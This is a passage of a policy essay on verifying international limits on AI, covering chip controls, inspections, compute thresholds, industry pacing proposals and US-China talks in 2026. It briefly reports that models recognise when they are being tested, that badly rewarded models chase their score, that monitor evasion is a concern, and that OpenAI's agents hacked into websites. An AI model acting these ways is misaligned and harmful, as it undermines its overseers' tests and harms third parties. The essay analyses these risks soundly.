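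Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry text to users but would be too slow for the group to join thousands of other chips in training a large model. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code. The method works less well against the reinforcement learning of 2026, because a model spends much of that training producing answers to problems, which looks like ordinary use.

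The most ambitious device they discuss is a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It saves snapshots of the chip's memory so inspectors can compare them with the work the owner declared, and an enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

Governments might also want to test each other's models. They could do this without learning each other's secrets if a protected part of a chip ran only code that both sides had approved. But existing chips may not withstand a state's hackers, and the tests are immature. Models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in December 2026.

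Interviews and whistleblowers are the remaining means of verification. They can reveal almost anything, including research that uses few chips, but they are slow and unreliable. A defector revealed the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme 16 years after it began.

Scher and Thiergart wrote when most of these methods still needed years of development, but they concluded that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology. I find this convincing for large training runs in known data centres, but much less so for small hidden runs and for research. The fourth premise is too strong as a general claim, since a government willing to let foreign inspectors live in its data centres could offer a good deal of assurance today.

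Such access would be very hard to grant, as a much friendlier inspection in 2026 showed. Anthropic invited METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the company had redacted much of the published report, making METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. A Chinese inspector would look for many of the same details.

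### Better algorithms and limits on computing power

A limit on training restrains AI only as long as better AI needs more training. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan gave a reason to doubt that it does, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capability. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models were the most capable in the world when they came out.

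Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. A government still relying on that threshold would have missed most of the year's Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, was an earlier sign of the same problem. Epoch AI estimated that its first stage of training used less computing power than that of the model before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

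MIRI's limit is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of 10^26, so Kaplan's figure doesn't show that the 2026 models would have been legal under the treaty. The limit would also become less effective each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a 10^26-operation model with 10^24 operations after about two and a half years. If the fall were threefold, it would take a little over four years.

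MIRI knew this, so its proposed treaty would let the coalition change the limits and would ban research that is meant to improve algorithms. But a halt of several decades would then depend mostly on the research ban, which would be the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to check, because a few people can work on algorithms without a building that satellites can see.

Researchers need chips to test whether an idea for a better algorithm works. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limits on chips would slow the discovery of better algorithms too. How much is unknown, but it determines whether MIRI's treaty could last for decades or only a few years.

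### What the industry has proposed

Several proposals for restraint in 2026 came from the AI companies that would have to exercise it. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI, but did not say when they should do so.

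Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown in September, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading laboratories would have to assess the risks of their models, submit the models to outside testing and admit resident evaluators. The government could block a training run it thought too risky. A laboratory that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one.

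Amodei opposes a general pause, and this plan is meant to slow development. The waiting period directly delays the step on which an intelligence explosion depends, but only by a few months. With an average lead of seven months, the United States could impose such a wait on its own two or three times before China caught up, even if Chinese laboratories didn't slow down. The power to block training could restrain development much more, since a government that blocked every dangerous run would be enforcing a cap.

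On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise only after developers had shown that they had adequate safeguards for the next level. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Of the three proposals, this is the closest to forgoing superhuman AI, because the limit would become permanent if nobody could ever show that the safeguards worked. But the agreement would be among laboratories, and it would not bind those that had not signed.

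A cap on AI capabilities requires a way to measure them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Lower perplexity means better prediction, as does lower pretraining loss, a closely related measure. Altman hoped the field would agree to "common limits" on this basis, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thought perplexity was a much better basis than computing power because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

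It doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining, though. Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

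A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was considerably more capable. Kaplan found the same pattern in three of Anthropic's models, whose scores rose from 130 to 140 while their loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz adds that companies divide text into different units and train on different data, so their loss figures are hard to compare.

Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If they reward a model badly during reinforcement learning, it can learn to chase its score instead of doing what they wanted. Kaplan proposed using several measures together instead, including general tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and checks by resident auditors on how much AI is speeding up research. These would give a better picture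 of the danger than one number, but they would be harder to put in a treaty because each requires judgement and two suspicious governments would need to agree on the result.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which companies get the government to write rules that protect them from competition, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The accusation is plausible for parts of the plan. A rich company can afford risk assessments and outside testing more easily than a new one, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR also found that Anthropic had sped up while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown, which won't have reassured sceptics.

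The accusation fits the waiting period less well, because the laboratories with the strongest models would have to wait first while their competitors caught up. A rule can also enrich the companies that asked for it and still make AI safer. The accusation matters mostly politically, because it gives officials a reason to ignore warnings from the people who have seen the most advanced systems.

None of the three proposals would by itself give Washington any assurance about Beijing. The employees asked for an international effort, but the law Amodei proposed would apply to American companies, and a cap agreed among laboratories would bind Chinese laboratories only if they joined.

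### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 to set up talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met in May 2024 but did not hold another round for more than two years, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University complained in an essay on resuming the talks.

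Biden and Xi went a little further in Peru in November 2024. They affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in the Slovak newspaper Pravda's article *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This shared position set up no inspections, and because it covers only one use of AI, a country could honour it fully while building superintelligence.

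When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman on promoting AI's development and improving its governance. The first session took place in New York in September, as part of a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry said vice premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carries the ministry's account, most of which is about trade.

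The September summit in Washington produced the clearest agreement so far, because both governments published it in similar terms. Under the Chinese foreign ministry's version, quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", which would next meet in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News.

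Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the White House said both sides had also adopted the name "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The matter is trivial, but it shows that one government's summary of a meeting may claim more than the other accepts.

Neither government explained what would count as an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each would have to tell the other. The channel could still be useful. In 2026 OpenAI admitted that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A working channel might prevent a government from mistaking such an intrusion for a deliberate attack and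 make it less likely to blame its rival for someone else's sabotage, but it would not slow either country in the AI race.

Trump made the limits of the agreement clear as Xi left, telling reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". This matters more for verification than his refusal to slow down. A leader could accept a slower race but refuse inspectors, or the reverse, but Trump ruled out both slowing down and inspections. China had less to hide, but it did not offer inspections either. Its foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was willing to continue the dialogue and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

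### Shenzhen and the November session

Bessent raised expectations slightly on 10 November, when he told an audience in New York that the two sides expected to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be a small step towards agreeing on what a good test is, which governments would have to do before they could test each other's models.

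Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the more general Chinese account, from Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts.

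The military agreement therefore rests on Bessent's word. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but less firm, since the White House published that one. The word "major" leaves room for autonomous drones, for which the Pentagon is setting up a command. The agreement also would not limit how capable a military AI could be, as long as a person approved its recommendations.

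Trump gave a broader account, announcing "joint guardrails" and telling a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said he would not accept them if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and repeated that whoever wins the race wins. Frudd (2026), who reported these remarks in *Bessent*, asked the White House for more detail but got no reply before publication. The remarks are a change of tone from September, when Trump called warnings about AI a hoax, but without details of the regulations they are weak evidence of a change in policy.

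Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the AI race. He said the United States had to stay ahead because its laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese companies can use through data centres abroad, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*.

The dialogue promised in September was due to meet again after the summit. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November but were still working out the agenda and who would attend. I know of no public account of whether the session took place or what it produced.

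The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents and, if Bessent is right, to keep people involved in military decisions. They are not known to have agreed to any limit on AI training, research or capabilities, so there is nothing for an inspector to check. Kyle Chan, who had testified to Congress about China's AI policy, told the AFP news agency before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The American lead in AI makes Trump unwilling to admit inspectors, but Chan thought that Trump's confidence in that lead also gave him more freedom to approve talks.
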